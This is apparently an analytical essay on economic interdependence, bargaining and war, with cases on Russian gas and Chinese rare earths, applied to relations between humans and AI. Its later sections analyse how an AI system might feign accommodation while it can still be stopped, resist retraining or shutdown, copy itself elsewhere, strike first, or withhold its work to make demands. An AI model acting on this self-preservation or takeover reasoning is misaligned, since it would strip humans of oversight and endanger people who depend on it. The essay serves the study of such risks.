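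Farrell and Newman called this the chokepoint effect. They also described a panopticon effect, in which a government uses a hub to gather information. After the attacks of September 2001, for example, the United States obtained SWIFT records to trace the financing of terrorism. To use either effect, a government needs a hub on its territory, laws that let it give orders to the companies that run the hub, and officials who can carry out the policy.

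Dependence on a shared hub is a second kind of exposure, besides the one that trade statistics record. A party might buy from dozens of suppliers and still depend on one company or government, because every supplier relies on the same hub. People who used ten AI services would be in that position if all ten ran on the same model.

### Russian gas and Europe

In 2021 Russia supplied the European Union with about 155 billion cubic metres of gas, around 45 percent of the EU's gas imports. Most of it came through pipelines, and several countries, including Germany, had no port that could receive gas by ship. Russia depended on this trade too, because the Siberian fields that supplied Europe had no pipeline to any other large customer.

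Gazprom, the state company that controls Russia's pipeline exports, gradually increased the pressure on Europe. In the last quarter of 2021 it sent Europe about a quarter less gas than a year earlier, while its storage sites there were unusually empty. Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, and the EU responded with sanctions. At the end of March, Russia demanded that buyers in "unfriendly" countries pay through a Russian bank that would convert their money into roubles. Gazprom cut off Poland and Bulgaria in April for refusing, and then Finland and several Dutch and Danish buyers. In June it began to reduce the flow through Nord Stream 1, the main pipeline to Germany, and by early September the flow had stopped. The Kremlin's spokesman blamed the sanctions and said that full supplies would not resume until the West lifted them.

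Europe gave in to Russia's payment demands but conceded little else. Some of the largest buyers, including Italy's Eni and Germany's Uniper, opened the accounts that Russia required. The EU left pipeline gas out of its sanctions, and at first it let the banks that handled energy payments keep using SWIFT. But it kept its sanctions in place, repeatedly added new ones, and continued to arm Ukraine.

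Replacing Russian gas was expensive. The benchmark price of gas in Europe rose from about 20 euros per megawatt-hour in early 2021 to more than 300 in August 2022. Bruegel, a research institute in Brussels, counted more than 500 billion euros in government support for households and firms. But the replacement was quick. European gas consumption fell by about 13 percent in 2022, and importers outbid Asian buyers for liquefied gas, which ships can deliver from anywhere. Germany opened its first terminal for importing liquefied gas that December, ten months after the invasion. By February 2023 the price had dropped to around 50 euros. Russia's share of EU gas imports was about 15 percent in 2023, rose to 19 percent in 2024 and fell to an estimated 13 percent in 2025. In January 2026 the EU adopted a law to end the remaining imports by late 2027.

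Luck played a part, since the winter of 2022–23 was mild and Chinese demand for liquefied gas fell by about a fifth. Pakistan and Bangladesh suffered power cuts because they could not afford the cargoes that Europe was bidding for. Europe also replaced some of its old dependence with dependence on the United States, which by 2025 supplied more than half of its liquefied gas.

In Keohane and Nye's terms, Europe turned out to be very sensitive but much less vulnerable. Russia was hurt for longer. Gazprom's exports outside the former Soviet Union fell from 185 billion cubic metres in 2021 to 101 billion in 2022. High prices made up for the drop at first, and Russia's budget took in more from oil and gas in 2022 than in 2021, but in 2023 Gazprom reported its first annual loss in more than twenty years.

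Gas may still have given Russia some power over Europe. Russia was demanding that Europe abandon a policy that many governments considered vital to their own security, and perhaps no plausible amount of gas was worth that. Once Gazprom had stopped the gas, it also had little left to threaten with. Hirschman's influence effect may have been strongest before the crisis. Germany supported Nord Stream 2, a second pipeline, for years after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, and German companies that bought Russian gas were among its advocates. It is hard to know how much of this support came from dependence and how much from a sincere belief that trade would make Russia more peaceful.

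### Chinese rare earths and the United States

Rare earths are seventeen metals, some of which are used to make strong permanent magnets for car motors, missiles and wind turbines. Small amounts of two of the metals, dysprosium and terbium, keep the magnets working at high temperatures. China refines about 90 percent of the world's rare earths and makes a similar share of the magnets. In 2024 the United States imported only about 170 million dollars' worth of rare-earth compounds and metals.

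Total trade suggested that the United States had the advantage over China. In 2024 it bought about 440 billion dollars of goods from China and sold it about 145 billion. Keohane (2025), in *Joseph S. Nye Jr*, an obituary of his co-author, calls this the "paradox of trade power", in which a country with a trade deficit gains political advantage because it can easily put up barriers that hurt the countries selling to it. Scott Bessent, the American Treasury secretary, reasoned the same way in April 2025 when he said that China was playing with "a pair of twos", a weak hand in poker.

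President Trump announced large new tariffs on April 2. Two days later, China began requiring export licences for seven rare earths and for magnets containing them. Both governments then raised tariffs further, until the American tariffs reached 145 percent and the Chinese tariffs 125 percent. In May, China's total magnet exports were about three quarters lower than a year earlier, and only about 46 tonnes went to the United States. Ford closed a car plant in Chicago for a week because it lacked magnets.

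The two sides then bargained in stages:

- In Geneva in May, the United States cut its new tariffs to 30 percent and China cut its own to 10 percent. Chinese licences remained slow, and the United States restricted sales to China of chip-design software, jet-engine parts and ethane.
- In London in June, China agreed to approve licences and the United States to lift those restrictions. About 350 tonnes of magnets reached the United States that month. In July the American government let Nvidia resume sales of one of its AI chips to China, and Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, linked the decision to the agreement on magnets.
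- In late September, the United States extended its export restrictions to companies at least half owned by firms already on its blacklist. On October 9, China added five more rare earths and announced that foreign companies would need its permission to export products in which Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 percent of the value. Trump threatened a further 100 percent tariff.
- On October 30, Trump and the Chinese leader Xi Jinping met in South Korea. China suspended the October rules for a year, until November 10, 2026, and promised to buy American soybeans. The United States suspended its ownership rule for a year and halved one of its tariffs, which left the new tariffs at about 20 percent.

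China kept the April licensing system throughout, but the United States lost some of its leverage. In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the emergency law behind most of these tariffs did not authorise them, so the president could no longer impose them overnight. This fits Farrell and Newman's point about institutions, that a government can use only the leverage its own laws allow.

The American retreat was partly a concession to China, but tariffs of 145 percent were also hurting American shops and frightening financial markets. That harm doesn't explain as easily why the United States relaxed its export restrictions. American officials had long said those restrictions were a matter of national security and not open to negotiation, yet they negotiated over them within months of losing magnets.

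Wagner's argument helps explain why such a small trade had such a large effect. The magnets in a car cost very little compared with the car, but a factory can't finish any cars without them. Chinese sellers had been charging a small fraction of what a cutoff would cost their customers, so China had a lot of unused bargaining power to turn into political concessions. Keohane's paradox relies on totals, and the United States was less dependent in total, but what mattered was that it couldn't replace one of its imports at short notice.

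The United States will need years to find an alternative to Chinese rare earths. In July 2025 the Defense Department agreed to invest 400 million dollars in MP Materials, which runs the country's main rare-earth mine. It guaranteed the company a minimum price for ten years and promised to buy the magnets from a new factory that the company planned to open in 2028. In May 2025 the Australian company Lynas began producing dysprosium oxide in Malaysia, the first commercial production of a separated heavy rare earth outside China in decades.

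Japan's experience suggests how long it takes to reduce dependence on a supplier. In 2010, shipments of rare earths from China to Japan stopped during a dispute over Japan's arrest of a Chinese fishing captain. Scholars disagree about how far Beijing ordered this. Japan then lent money to Lynas, built up stocks and redesigned products to use less of the metals. Its reliance on China fell from about 90 percent to about 60 percent over more than a decade. The United States was less persistent. An American company, Molycorp, reopened the country's main mine when prices were high, but Chinese supplies returned, prices collapsed, and Molycorp went bankrupt in 2015.

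China found substitutes for American customers much faster. Its exports to the United States fell by about 20 percent in 2025, but its total exports grew by more than 5 percent and its trade surplus reached a record of about $1.2 trillion.

| | Russian gas | Chinese rare earths |
|---|---|---|
| Dependent side | European Union | United States |
| Supplier's position | 45% of EU gas imports in 2021 | About 90% of world refining |
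| What the supplier wanted | Payment through a Russian bank, then an end to sanctions | Lower tariffs and looser export restrictions |
| What it got | The payment terms, from some buyers | Lower tariffs, access to some restricted technology and a one-year pause in a new export rule |
| Speed of substitution | Russia's share down by two thirds in two years | In Japan, from 90% to 60% in over a decade |
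| Cost to the supplier | Most of its largest market | Small |

Two cases cannot establish a rule, and these two differ in other ways. Russia was fighting a war in Europe when it made its demands, while China was responding to tariffs that many Americans also disliked. Still, as Keohane and Nye would predict, the supplier got more where substitutes were further away and where it lost less by waiting.

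### Why using trade power weakens it

Keohane doubts that trade power lasts once a government starts to use it, because threats drive large and powerful states such as China to become more self-reliant. The less reliable a trading partner is, the more a country will pay to protect itself. He notes that China has deliberately reduced its dependence on American markets and technology in recent years. This is the second of Emerson's four changes, caused here by the stronger side's behaviour.

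Hirschman came to a similar view in a 1978 article that looked back critically on his book. He argued that a large difference in dependence brings a large difference in attention. The dominant country has many partners and gives little attention to any small one. The dependent country thinks about the relationship constantly, so it works harder to escape than the dominant country does to prevent it.

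Both arguments have limits. Keohane refers to large and powerful states, which can afford worse and more expensive goods. Ahmed and Chorev (2026) report in *Strategic Autonomy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* that most countries now regard deep interdependence as a vulnerability and try to reduce it. They expect advances in AI to frustrate those attempts. Using AI to increase national power requires many layers of capability, so middle-sized powers may fall further behind the leaders, and even the leaders will still depend on outside resources and other countries.

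Hirschman's argument depends on the dominant side being distracted, which is a reasonable assumption about a foreign ministry dealing with two hundred countries. The assumption fits an AI system poorly if the system could run as many copies of itself as it had computers for, because it could then give as much attention to human attempts at self-reliance as the humans did.

### A dependent party that cannot find substitutes

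On January 1, 2025, Gazprom stopped sending gas to Transnistria, a breakaway region of Moldova that Russia supports and that had long burned Russian gas without paying for it. Ukraine had ended the transit of Russian gas through its territory that day, and Gazprom declined to use another route, citing an old Moldovan debt. Transnistria had no other supplier. Homes lost central heating and hot water, nearly all industry closed, and the authorities cut off electricity for hours each day. The rest of Moldova was better prepared. It had relied on a Transnistrian power station that burned the same gas, but it had spent the previous few years building links to Romania and the European market, and it bought its electricity there instead. Household bills rose by more than half, but homes kept their electricity.

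The Transnistrian authorities accepted new supplies in February through an arrangement that Moscow paid for. They had no bargaining power, and the region remains as exposed as before. As the bargaining model predicts for one-sided dependence, the region's helplessness did not lead to violence.

How quickly a party can find substitutes matters as much as whether it can find them. A cutoff begins to hurt within days or weeks, but Europe needed about a year to get through the worst of its gas shortage, even though it had money and could buy on a world market. It got through the first winter because it had filled its gas stores to about 95 percent by November 2022. A party that starts looking for substitutes after the threat arrives will usually have to concede something in the meantime. Preparing earlier is difficult too, as Molycorp's bankruptcy shows. A substitute that costs more than the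 original loses money in every year without a crisis, so somebody has to pay to maintain it.

For people who rely on AI, the equivalent of full gas stores would be the ability to run power grids, hospitals and food distribution without it, at least badly and for a while. Having several independent AI suppliers would also help, as gas from Norway and the United States helped Europe, unless they all stopped at once. But people lose skills they don't use, and a firm that kept staff who could do the work without AI would have higher costs than its competitors. So people may lose the ability to do without AI for ordinary commercial reasons, long before anyone uses their dependence to make a demand.

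A dependent side that cannot find a substitute can still make Emerson's other three changes. It can reduce its own need, as Europe did by burning less gas, though a 13 percent cut did not come close to replacing what Russia had supplied. It can rely on the other side's need for something it has, as the United States did when China wanted chip-design software, engines and AI chips that the Americans could trade for magnets. It can also control the other side's alternatives, as workers do when they all join one union.

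A supplier that can cut off the other side has a reason to settle only while it needs something from them. Gazprom lost its best customers by cutting them off, and China still wanted American technology, so each had a reason to settle. An AI system that needed nothing from humans could withhold its work for as long as it liked. It could demand anything up to the full value of that work to the people who had come to rely on it. If people could no longer feed themselves without the system, their lives would depend on its work, and its demands would be limited only by how much it wanted from them.

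## What happens when dependence is expected to change

In the bargaining model, two sides that know each other's strength reach a deal, however unequal they are. That result assumes neither side expects its position to change. A government that expects to be much weaker or much more dependent in ten years may prefer to fight now, even when some deal would leave both sides better off.

### Why a declining side may fight

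Suppose two countries, one declining and one rising, dispute a prize worth 100 in each of two periods. A war in the first period costs each side 10 and gives the winner both prizes. The declining country would win with probability 0.7, so the war is worth 0.7 × 200 − 10 = 130 to it. The war is worth 0.3 × 200 − 10 = 50 to the rising country.

By the second period, the declining side's chance of winning falls to 0.2. A war over the one remaining prize would then be worth only 20 − 10 = 10 to it, so it should accept an offer of 10 from the rising side. In the first period, the rising side can offer at most the whole prize, worth 100. Peace is therefore worth at most 100 + 10 = 110 to the declining side, so it fights.

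If the declining side got 100 now and 40 later, it would have 140 and the rising side would have 60, so each would be 10 better off than if they fought. But this deal runs into the commitment problem, because the rising side would have no reason to hand over the 40 later and no court could make it do so.

Fearon stressed that a declining side in this position fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, and need not fear an attack. It may also understand its rival's aims perfectly. Fearon illustrated this with the 1991 war over Kuwait. Iraq was not going to invade the United States, but if it had gone on to conquer Saudi Arabia, its control of oil would have given it leverage over the United States, which relied on oil. In Fearon's reading, the United States fought to prevent that future dependence.

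A rising side can sometimes avoid the war by limiting its own growth. If the declining side in the example still had even odds in the second period, it could count on 50 − 10, or 40, and peace would be worth up to 140 to it. The rising side would get 60, more than the 50 it expects from war. Fearon thought that the old European practice of "compensation" worked this way. A state that gained territory would let its rivals gain some too, which gave them less reason to attack it.

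*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) calculates how large a shift in power must be to rule out a peaceful bargain. In the example, the rising side could get 0.8 × 100 − 10, or 70, by fighting in the second period, so it would never keep a promise that left it with less than 70. The most it can credibly promise the declining side is therefore 30. Peace would then be worth at most 130 to the declining side, exactly what war is worth to it. If the declining side's later chance of winning were 0.1 instead of 0.2, it could count on at most 20, and no bargaining procedure could prevent war.

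In general, war follows when power shifts by more than the two sides would save by not fighting. For very patient governments, if a war would destroy a fifth of everything in dispute, the chance of victory has to shift by more than 25 percentage points. The shift also has to be fast, because if it happened in many small steps, the stronger side could make up for each one as it happened.

It is uncertain how often this causes real wars. Fearon quotes the historian A. J. P. Taylor's claim that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war, but Fearon himself thinks such fears probably lead to war only in combination with other causes. He gives Germany's fear of Russian growth in 1914 as an example.

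### Trade that will last and trade that won't

Now suppose the declining side also earns 15 each period from trade with the rising side, and that a war would end the trade.

| Case | First period | Second period | Peace is worth up to | War is worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No trade | 100 | 10 | 110 | 130 |
| Trade lasts | 100 + 15 | 10 + 15 | 140 | 130 |
| Declining side expects a cut-off after the first period | 100 + 15 | 10 | 125 | 130 |

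Peace can hold only in the middle row. First-period trade is the same in the last two rows, so a researcher who recorded only current trade could not tell a pair of countries at peace from a pair about to fight.

Peace is worth at most 140 to the declining side. In the second period, the rising side could also take the last 10 of the prize, because the declining side would rather keep its trade than fight over 10. Peace would then be worth 130, the same as war. Lasting trade therefore protects peace reliably only if it is worth somewhat more than 15, or if the rising side does not take everything it could.

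Copeland's trade expectations theory, which underlies his account of Germany before 1914, rests on similar reasoning. He argues that a dependent state chooses between peace and war based on the trade it expects in future. *Roundtable, Volume VIII, No. 11* (McAllister, Fordham and colleagues, 2016) collects three reviews of his book and his reply, which includes a numerical example. A country's economy is worth 100 without trade and 110 with it. Trading requires the country to specialise, so its economy would fall to 85 if its partner cut it off. Copeland counts its dependence as 25, made up of 10 in lost gains and 15 in adjustment costs. Suppose the partner would gain only 7 from trade and would fall to 95 if cut off. Its dependence is then 12. The first country therefore has more reason than its partner to keep the peace while it expects trade to continue, and more to fear when it doesn't.

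Copeland assumes that leaders care above all about their country's long-term security. A trade cut-off matters to them because it would make their country fall behind its rivals. Morelli and Sonno list six things that can make a trading partner less reliable in his theory, including the partner's fear of the dependent country's growth, the exhaustion of the partner's own raw materials, and a legislature that blocks its government's trade policy. Expectations can also get worse through a spiral. The dependent country builds up its forces to protect its supplies, the partner takes alarm and restricts trade, and the dependent country feels even less secure.

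Copeland's longest case study is Japan. The United States cut off Japan's oil in 1941, and Japanese leaders tried three rounds of negotiation to get it back. They moved firmly towards war only in late November, when it was clear that President Roosevelt would not relent, even though they rated their chances of victory as low. Copeland thinks Roosevelt had a strong reason to refuse, because Japan would probably have attacked the Soviet Union, which was already fighting Germany, if its oil had been restored.

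Expecting more trade can also improve relations between countries that trade very little. Copeland argues that the United States and the Soviet Union became friendlier between 1972 and 1974 because both expected more trade, and that relations worsened again when disputes in the American Congress undermined Soviet hopes.

### Objections to Copeland's theory

Erik Gartzke, who co-wrote the studies of investment and of 1914 discussed earlier, doubts that considering future trade is a new idea. In *Theoretical and Methodological Reflections on Economic Interdependence and War* (2017), he points out that the cost of lost trade always lies in the future, since a loss that has already happened cannot deter anyone. The political scientist Benjamin Fordham made much the same point in the roundtable, saying that Copeland had simply measured the opportunity cost of war correctly. Copeland replied that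 other scholars nearly always measure this cost by current trade, which can be high just when leaders expect to lose it, and that they leave out the costs of adjustment.

On this point, Copeland's critics seem right about the theory, because the table above is an ordinary opportunity-cost calculation with the second period included. But most statistical studies of trade and war measure only the first period, so Copeland seems right about the practice.

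Gartzke's other theoretical objections are harder to answer. Trade may strengthen one partner more than the other. If both governments can foresee this, the one that will fall behind has a reason to oppose the trade, however long it would last. In the two-period example, trade would not help if it also caused the declining side's chance of winning to fall from 0.7 to 0.2. Copeland answered a similar criticism from another reviewer, Richard Maass, by saying that the less dependent state accepts some relative loss because trade gives it leverage and secures its rival's cooperation. That loss may be worth accepting as long as the rival remains dependent.

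Governments may also have different expectations about the future. Gartzke argues that war then depends on what leaders believe about trade, and that Copeland explains too little about where those beliefs come from. Snyder praised the theory and the historical research but concluded that important questions remained about how to develop and test the theory. Copeland concedes that nobody can measure past leaders' expectations accurately. He relies on their private documents and treats tariffs as a rough sign of what a government might have expected.

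The choice of cases is another weakness. Copeland examined 40 periods between 1790 and 1991 in which great powers had crises or wars, or ended long rivalries. He judged that economic ties mattered in 30 of them, and that his theory explained at least part of what happened in 26. He credited the ordinary argument about the cost of lost trade with only three. But if trade had kept two countries from ever becoming rivals, they would not be in his sample, so the low count is little evidence of how many wars the fear of losing trade prevented. Gartzke makes this objection, as do Morelli and Sonno.

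Gartzke adds that big wars are very expensive, and that fewer than 4 percent of pairs of countries since 1945 have traded enough with each other to substantially change what such a war would cost. In the example, 15 a period matters because peace and war are already close in value. If war were worth 180 to the declining side, no likely amount of trade would keep it from going to war.

Another reviewer, Patrick Shea, asked how far ahead leaders look, and noted that a country cut off from trade can rebuild its old industries and recover from 85 to 100. Copeland replied that its rivals might have reached 115 to 130 by then. His reply is convincing for a state that fears its neighbours, as Japan did, but less so for one that mainly wants to be rich.

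### Wars to escape dependence

Bonfatti and O'Rourke's *An Economic Theory of Import Dependence and War* models how dependence on trade may lead a rising country to attack the dominant power, whereas in the usual account of preventive war the dominant power attacks before its rival catches up. A country that industrialises quickly needs more imported oil, ore and food, and a dominant power with a strong navy can stop the ships that carry them. As the rising country gets richer, it also has more to lose from a blockade. Bonfatti and O'Rourke suggest that this may have happened at key moments in the early twentieth century, and Japan in 1941 fits the pattern.

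Benson and colleagues show that an expected rise in dependence can cause war even if military strength never changes. Suppose A and B are equally strong and dispute a prize of 100 in each of three periods. A war costs each side 10 and settles all the remaining prizes. They also trade, which is worth 2 a period to each. B could replace A's goods at no cost today, but by the second period B's factories will rely on them, and losing them would cost B 60.

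A war now is worth 150 − 10 = 140 to B. A war in the second period would be worth only 100 − 10 − 60 = 30, so from then on A has to leave B with only 30 in total. Even if A gives B everything in the first period, peace is worth 102 + 30 = 132 to B, which is less than 140, so B fights now.

But A can prevent the war by ending the trade at once. B will then never become dependent and can count on 90 over the last two periods, so 50 in the first period is enough to keep it at peace. A gets the remaining 160, compared with 140 from a war. A would prefer war only if it could keep trading with B during the fighting and that trade was worth more than the 20 that the two sides would lose by fighting.

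This may explain why wars over growing dependence are rare. Governments can foresee the danger and limit how much they trade, or how quickly they come to rely on it. Benson and colleagues mention Taiwan's policy of shifting trade from China towards South Asia, Australia and New Zealand, and the American effort to reduce reliance on China for critical goods. They add that war breaks out only if the rise in dependence is large and quick and war would not destroy too much of the trade.

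They seem to disagree with Copeland, since he treats cutting off trade as a cause of war and they treat it as a way to keep the peace. Much of the difference comes from when trade stops. B loses very little if A stops trading in the first period, but if A stops after B's factories have come to rely on A's goods, B loses 60 and is roughly where Japan was when it lost its oil.

People deciding how much to rely on AI are at least partly in B's position. The example suggests that limits on that reliance are easiest to set early, while people can still manage without AI. The AI, or the company that controls it, might even gain by accepting such limits if frightened governments would otherwise try to shut the AI down.

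### Capability that grows fast and is hard to measure

Goldstein thinks humans and AI systems would have unusual trouble keeping a deal, because the balance of power between them could change faster than it does between states. Developers keep adding data and computing power, and they know roughly how much improvement to expect from each addition. AI systems may also gain some abilities suddenly, and they may help design their own successors, which would speed up later improvements. A deal that reflected the balance of power one year could be badly out of date the next.

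Goldstein regards sudden jumps in power as the most dangerous changes, because Fearon found that rational governments can often bargain their way through gradual ones. But Goldstein's evidence for jumps comes from test scores, and a test that gives no credit for nearly correct answers can show a jump when the underlying skill has improved smoothly. It is harder to know whether the odds of winning a conflict would jump. They might if one ability, such as breaking into military networks, turned out to be decisive.

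The difficulty of measuring AI makes this worse. Goldstein notes that nobody knows how to convert an AI's test score into a chance of victory. He also expects humans to be overconfident. Many people think AI systems could never be more than obedient tools, and someone certain of winning will see no reason to offer a deal.

Some of the likely disputes between humans and AI systems are over things that would change their relative power. If an AI system wants permission to improve itself, any compromise that allows some improvement also makes it stronger in the next negotiation. An AI system that accepts a reliable off-switch is weaker from then on. Similarly, in 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union a few tiny islands near Leningrad, partly because the Finns expected Stalin to use them to demand more, and the two countries went to war.

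Humans and AI may be able to compromise on self-improvement, though Goldstein sees no obvious way to do so. According to Powell, war over something that brings power becomes likely only when even a small concession greatly changes the odds of winning. If humans could allow improvement in small steps and test the system after each one, neither side would have to accept a large loss at once. An off-switch is harder to divide this way because it either works or it doesn't.

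Goldstein draws several proposals from his analysis:

- To reduce disagreement about who would win, he suggests better tests of abilities that matter in war, war games that include AI systems, and more research into how the systems work internally. He would also design AI systems to analyse evidence in the way humans do.
- To slow the change in power, he suggests limits on how fast capabilities grow and on the use of AI to improve AI.
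- To help contain a war if one started, he would make the two sides more alike. He suggests a clear distinction between civilian and military AI systems, and perhaps a territory for AI systems, such as Antarctica, whose borders could serve as a limit that both sides recognised.
- To give AI systems a peaceful way to pursue their goals, he suggests including them in democratic institutions, either in existing countries or in a democratic AI state.

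He also recommends more trade between humans and AI systems, supported by legal rights for AI.

Only the limits on growth deal directly with the commitment problem. They work the same way as the rising side's choice in the two-period example to leave its rival with even odds. Better measurement would help two sides that disagree about the odds, but it could also give the declining side more reason to act by making its coming loss of power easier to see. Powell describes how Britain made one concession after another to Hitler in the 1930s while it was unsure of his aims, and went to war when it became confident that no acceptable concession would satisfy him. The proposed AI territory carries a different risk, since AI systems could use the land to build the power stations and factories that would end their dependence on humans.

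Goldstein concedes that strategic models of conflict stop applying once one side is vastly stronger, but the models still apply to the years before then. If humans expect AI systems to become that much stronger, the second period in the example is worth nothing to humans unless the systems are generous. Peace is then worth at most 100 to humans, or 115 with trade that will soon end, so they have a stronger reason than before to act in the first period.

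### Which side would have reason to act early

Humans are the declining side here, so the example implies that they have the stronger reason to act first. While they still controlled the computers, they could do so without anything like a war, by refusing to train more capable systems or switching off existing ones. The income and convenience people get from AI give them a reason to wait, as trade does in the example, but only if they expect AI systems to keep serving them once the systems no longer need people.

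Humans also do not act as a single decision-maker. A company that profits from AI this year may bear very little of the loss if humans are in a weaker position later. Governments may disagree about whether that loss will happen, and each may hope that others will pay to prevent it. So humans could have good reason to act early and still not do it.

A rising AI system would usually have reason to wait. In the first period of the example, the rising side is willing to give up the whole prize because it will do much better later. An AI system with its own goals might therefore be very accommodating while humans could still stop it. A system that shared human goals would behave the same way, so this behaviour would be poor evidence of how a system would act once humans could no longer stop it. Humans would need other evidence to tell the two apart, such as studies of how the system works internally.

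In some situations, though, an AI system would have reason to act early:

- It might expect its makers to retrain it or replace it with a newer model. AI systems in general would then be getting stronger while this one was about to lose all its power, which would put it in the position of the declining side.
- It might expect humans to cut off its electricity or chips. This is the danger that Copeland and Bonfatti and O'Rourke describe, in which a party that needs its supplies fights because it does not trust its supplier. Threats to switch off AI systems could have this effect on one that was able to do something about them.
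- It might expect humans to attack. Goldstein notes that a rising power which foresees a preventive attack may strike first.

An advantage from striking first would make this more dangerous for both sides. Suppose two sides are dividing 100, a war would cost each of them 10, and whichever attacks first has a 65 percent chance of winning everything. Each can then expect 55 from a surprise attack (65 minus the cost of 10), and no division of 100 gives both sides 55. Fearon compares this to two gunmen who would rather live in peace than fight a duel, but who would each most like to shoot the other in the back. He doubts that the advantage is often so large between states, and notes that leaders did not reason this way even in July 1914. Between humans and AI it could be larger. People could cut the power to a data centre in seconds if they caught the AI system inside off guard, and an AI system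 that caught people off guard might copy itself elsewhere just as quickly.

If AI remains a tool, the declining side could be a country whose rival is about to build a much more powerful system. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, a post on LessWrong, argues that the commitment problem creates a significant risk of pre-emptive war before one state develops superintelligence. Trade might restrain the country that is behind, but only if its government expects the leading country to keep buying from it. A country whose machines could make almost everything would have much less reason to buy from others.

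## The proposal to keep peace with AI through trade

In the two-period example, peace fails because no court can make the rising side keep its promise later. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) proposes building peace on promises that courts can enforce, by giving advanced AI systems the legal right to make contracts, own property and sue. Salib and Goldstein expect humans and AI systems to gain so much from trading with each other that neither side will want to attack, and they cite research on trade and war in support.

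The proposal concerns AI systems that are partly misaligned, can anticipate what humans will do, and are very roughly as powerful as humans. It does not depend on whether they are conscious.

### Why both sides attack in the first game

Under current law, an AI system belongs to the company that made it. A company whose system shares 40 percent of the company's goals would gain by replacing it with one that shares 80 percent. The old system cannot pursue its goals once the company has deleted or retrained it, so it has a reason to resist. The police and courts would take the company's side. The company gets most of the benefit of a shutdown, but everyone shares the risk that the AI system will fight back.

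Salib and Goldstein model this as a game in which humans and AI each choose whether to attack or ignore the other. A human attack could mean shutting the AI down, retraining it or controlling it completely. An AI attack is anything that permanently stops humans from pursuing their own goals.

| | AI attacks | AI ignores humans |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AI 0 |
| Humans ignore AI | Humans 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

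If the AI ignores humans, humans get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by leaving it alone. If the AI attacks, they get 1,000 by fighting back and nothing if they don't. Humans do better by attacking in both cases, and the AI faces the same choice. Both therefore attack and get 1,000, although each would have had 3,000 if neither had attacked. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Only the order of the payoffs matters, and that order assumes that an attacker that wins takes resources the loser would have used, that fighting destroys some of those resources, and that striking first is much better than being caught off guard. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other payoffs would produce a different game. For example, if each side needed the other so much that a successful attack left the attacker with only 2,500, neither would want to attack a peaceful opponent, and peace would be possible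 without any new rights.

The game also leaves out the deals that matter in the bargaining model, in which the two sides split what they might fight over. Salib and Goldstein discuss such deals elsewhere in the article, but the game describes what happens if neither side can trust the other to respect a split.

### Why a treaty or a ban on harming AI would not be enough

Humans and AI could sign a treaty not to fight, but nobody could enforce it. If the AI broke the treaty and won, no courts would be left to punish it, and perhaps no people. If humans broke it and won, the AI would no longer exist to seek a remedy. Threatening AI systems with punishment would not help either, because a system that already expects its owner to delete it has nothing more to lose.

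Salib and Goldstein also consider protections like those that many countries give animals, such as a ban on deleting AI systems or changing their goals without consent. Companies could still make the systems work for them. In their model of this case, humans exploit the AI and get 3,500, while the AI obeys and gets 1,500. The AI would get only 1,000 by rebelling, so there is no war.

This peace depends on the exact payoffs. Suppose that attacking a peaceful opponent is worth 3,999 instead of 5,000. Humans must give the AI at least 1,000 to keep it from rebelling, which leaves them with no more than 2,999. They would do better to leave an obedient AI alone and get 3,000, but an AI left alone gains most by attacking, so no level of protection keeps the peace.

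Such protections also cost humans money whenever they apply. An AI system would have reason to doubt that humans would keep them, especially if humans expected the system to become more powerful.

### Small trades that courts can enforce

An ordinary sale can be a prisoner's dilemma too. In the article's example, a buyer and a seller each get 3 from an honest sale and 1 from no sale. A buyer who takes the goods without paying gets 5 and leaves the seller with nothing, and a seller who takes the money without delivering also gets 5. Each has a reason to cheat, so strangers may not trade.

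A contract changes these payoffs. If the buyer refuses to pay, the seller can sue, and after compensation and legal costs each ends up with 2. Both now gain more from honest trade than from cheating. Courts can enforce the contract because they will still exist after someone breaks it.

Under the proposal, an AI system might design a vaccine in exchange for computing power that it can use as it likes. Today its owner could forbid the deal, confiscate the computing power or delete the system. Salib and Goldstein would therefore give AI systems not only the right to make contracts but also the rights to own property and to sue over theft or damage. Corporations already have these rights. Salib and Goldstein would not give AI systems a right to improve themselves, to copy themselves without oversight or to keep their activities private, since each of these could quickly change the balance of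 power or hide a change in it. They take no firm position on voting and other political rights.

Salib and Goldstein then combine the two games. In each round, the two sides can trade and get 3 each, or one can attack, which ends the game. After 1,667 rounds, each side has earned 5,001 from trade, slightly more than the 5,000 from a successful attack. They conclude that each side can now believe the other's promise to respect contracts, because a side that broke its promise would lose more than it gained.

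### How much future trade is worth

This comparison treats the gains from past trade as something an attacker would lose. In the combined game, a successful attacker ends up with a total of 5,000 no matter when it attacks or how much it has already earned. But an AI system that had bought computers would presumably still have them after a war, so only expected future trade would give it a reason not to attack.

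A three-round example in the article's appendix shows how much it matters whether an attacker keeps its earlier earnings. Each round of trade gives both sides 4, attacking a peaceful opponent brings 10, and each side gets 2 if both attack. Three rounds of trade bring 12, more than the 10 from an attack, so both sides trade throughout. But if an attacker keeps its earlier earnings, each side has 8 by the third round and can add 4 by trading or 10 by attacking, so both attack. Knowing this, each side has no future trade to protect in the second round and attacks then too. The same reasoning applies to the first round.

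Trade can still keep the peace if neither side knows when the trade will end. Let *d* be the discount factor, the value of a gain in the next round compared with the same gain now. Endless trade at 3 a round is then worth 3 + 3*d* + 3*d*² + … = 3/(1 − *d*), which is more than 5,000 only if *d* is above 0.9994.

| Discount factor per round | Endless trade at 3 a round | Endless trade at 0.3 a round |
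|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 3,000 | 300 |
| 0.9994 | 5,000 | 500 |
| 0.9995 | 6,000 | 600 |
| 0.9999 | 30,000 | 3,000 |
| 0.99995 | 60,000 | 6,000 |

In a footnote, Salib and Goldstein write that discounting would generally just mean that cooperation needs more rounds to win. That is true with a discount factor of 0.9995, where trade overtakes the attack after 3,583 rounds instead of 1,667. With a factor of 0.999, trade never overtakes the attack, because even endless trade is worth only 3,000.

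Whether 0.9994 is a demanding condition depends on the length of a round. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (Filan 2025, *44 - Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety*), Salib described the game as a choice that the two sides make every day. With daily rounds, 0.9994 a round compounds to about 0.80 a year, so each side must value next year's gains at least 80 percent as much as this year's. Most governments and companies are more patient than that.

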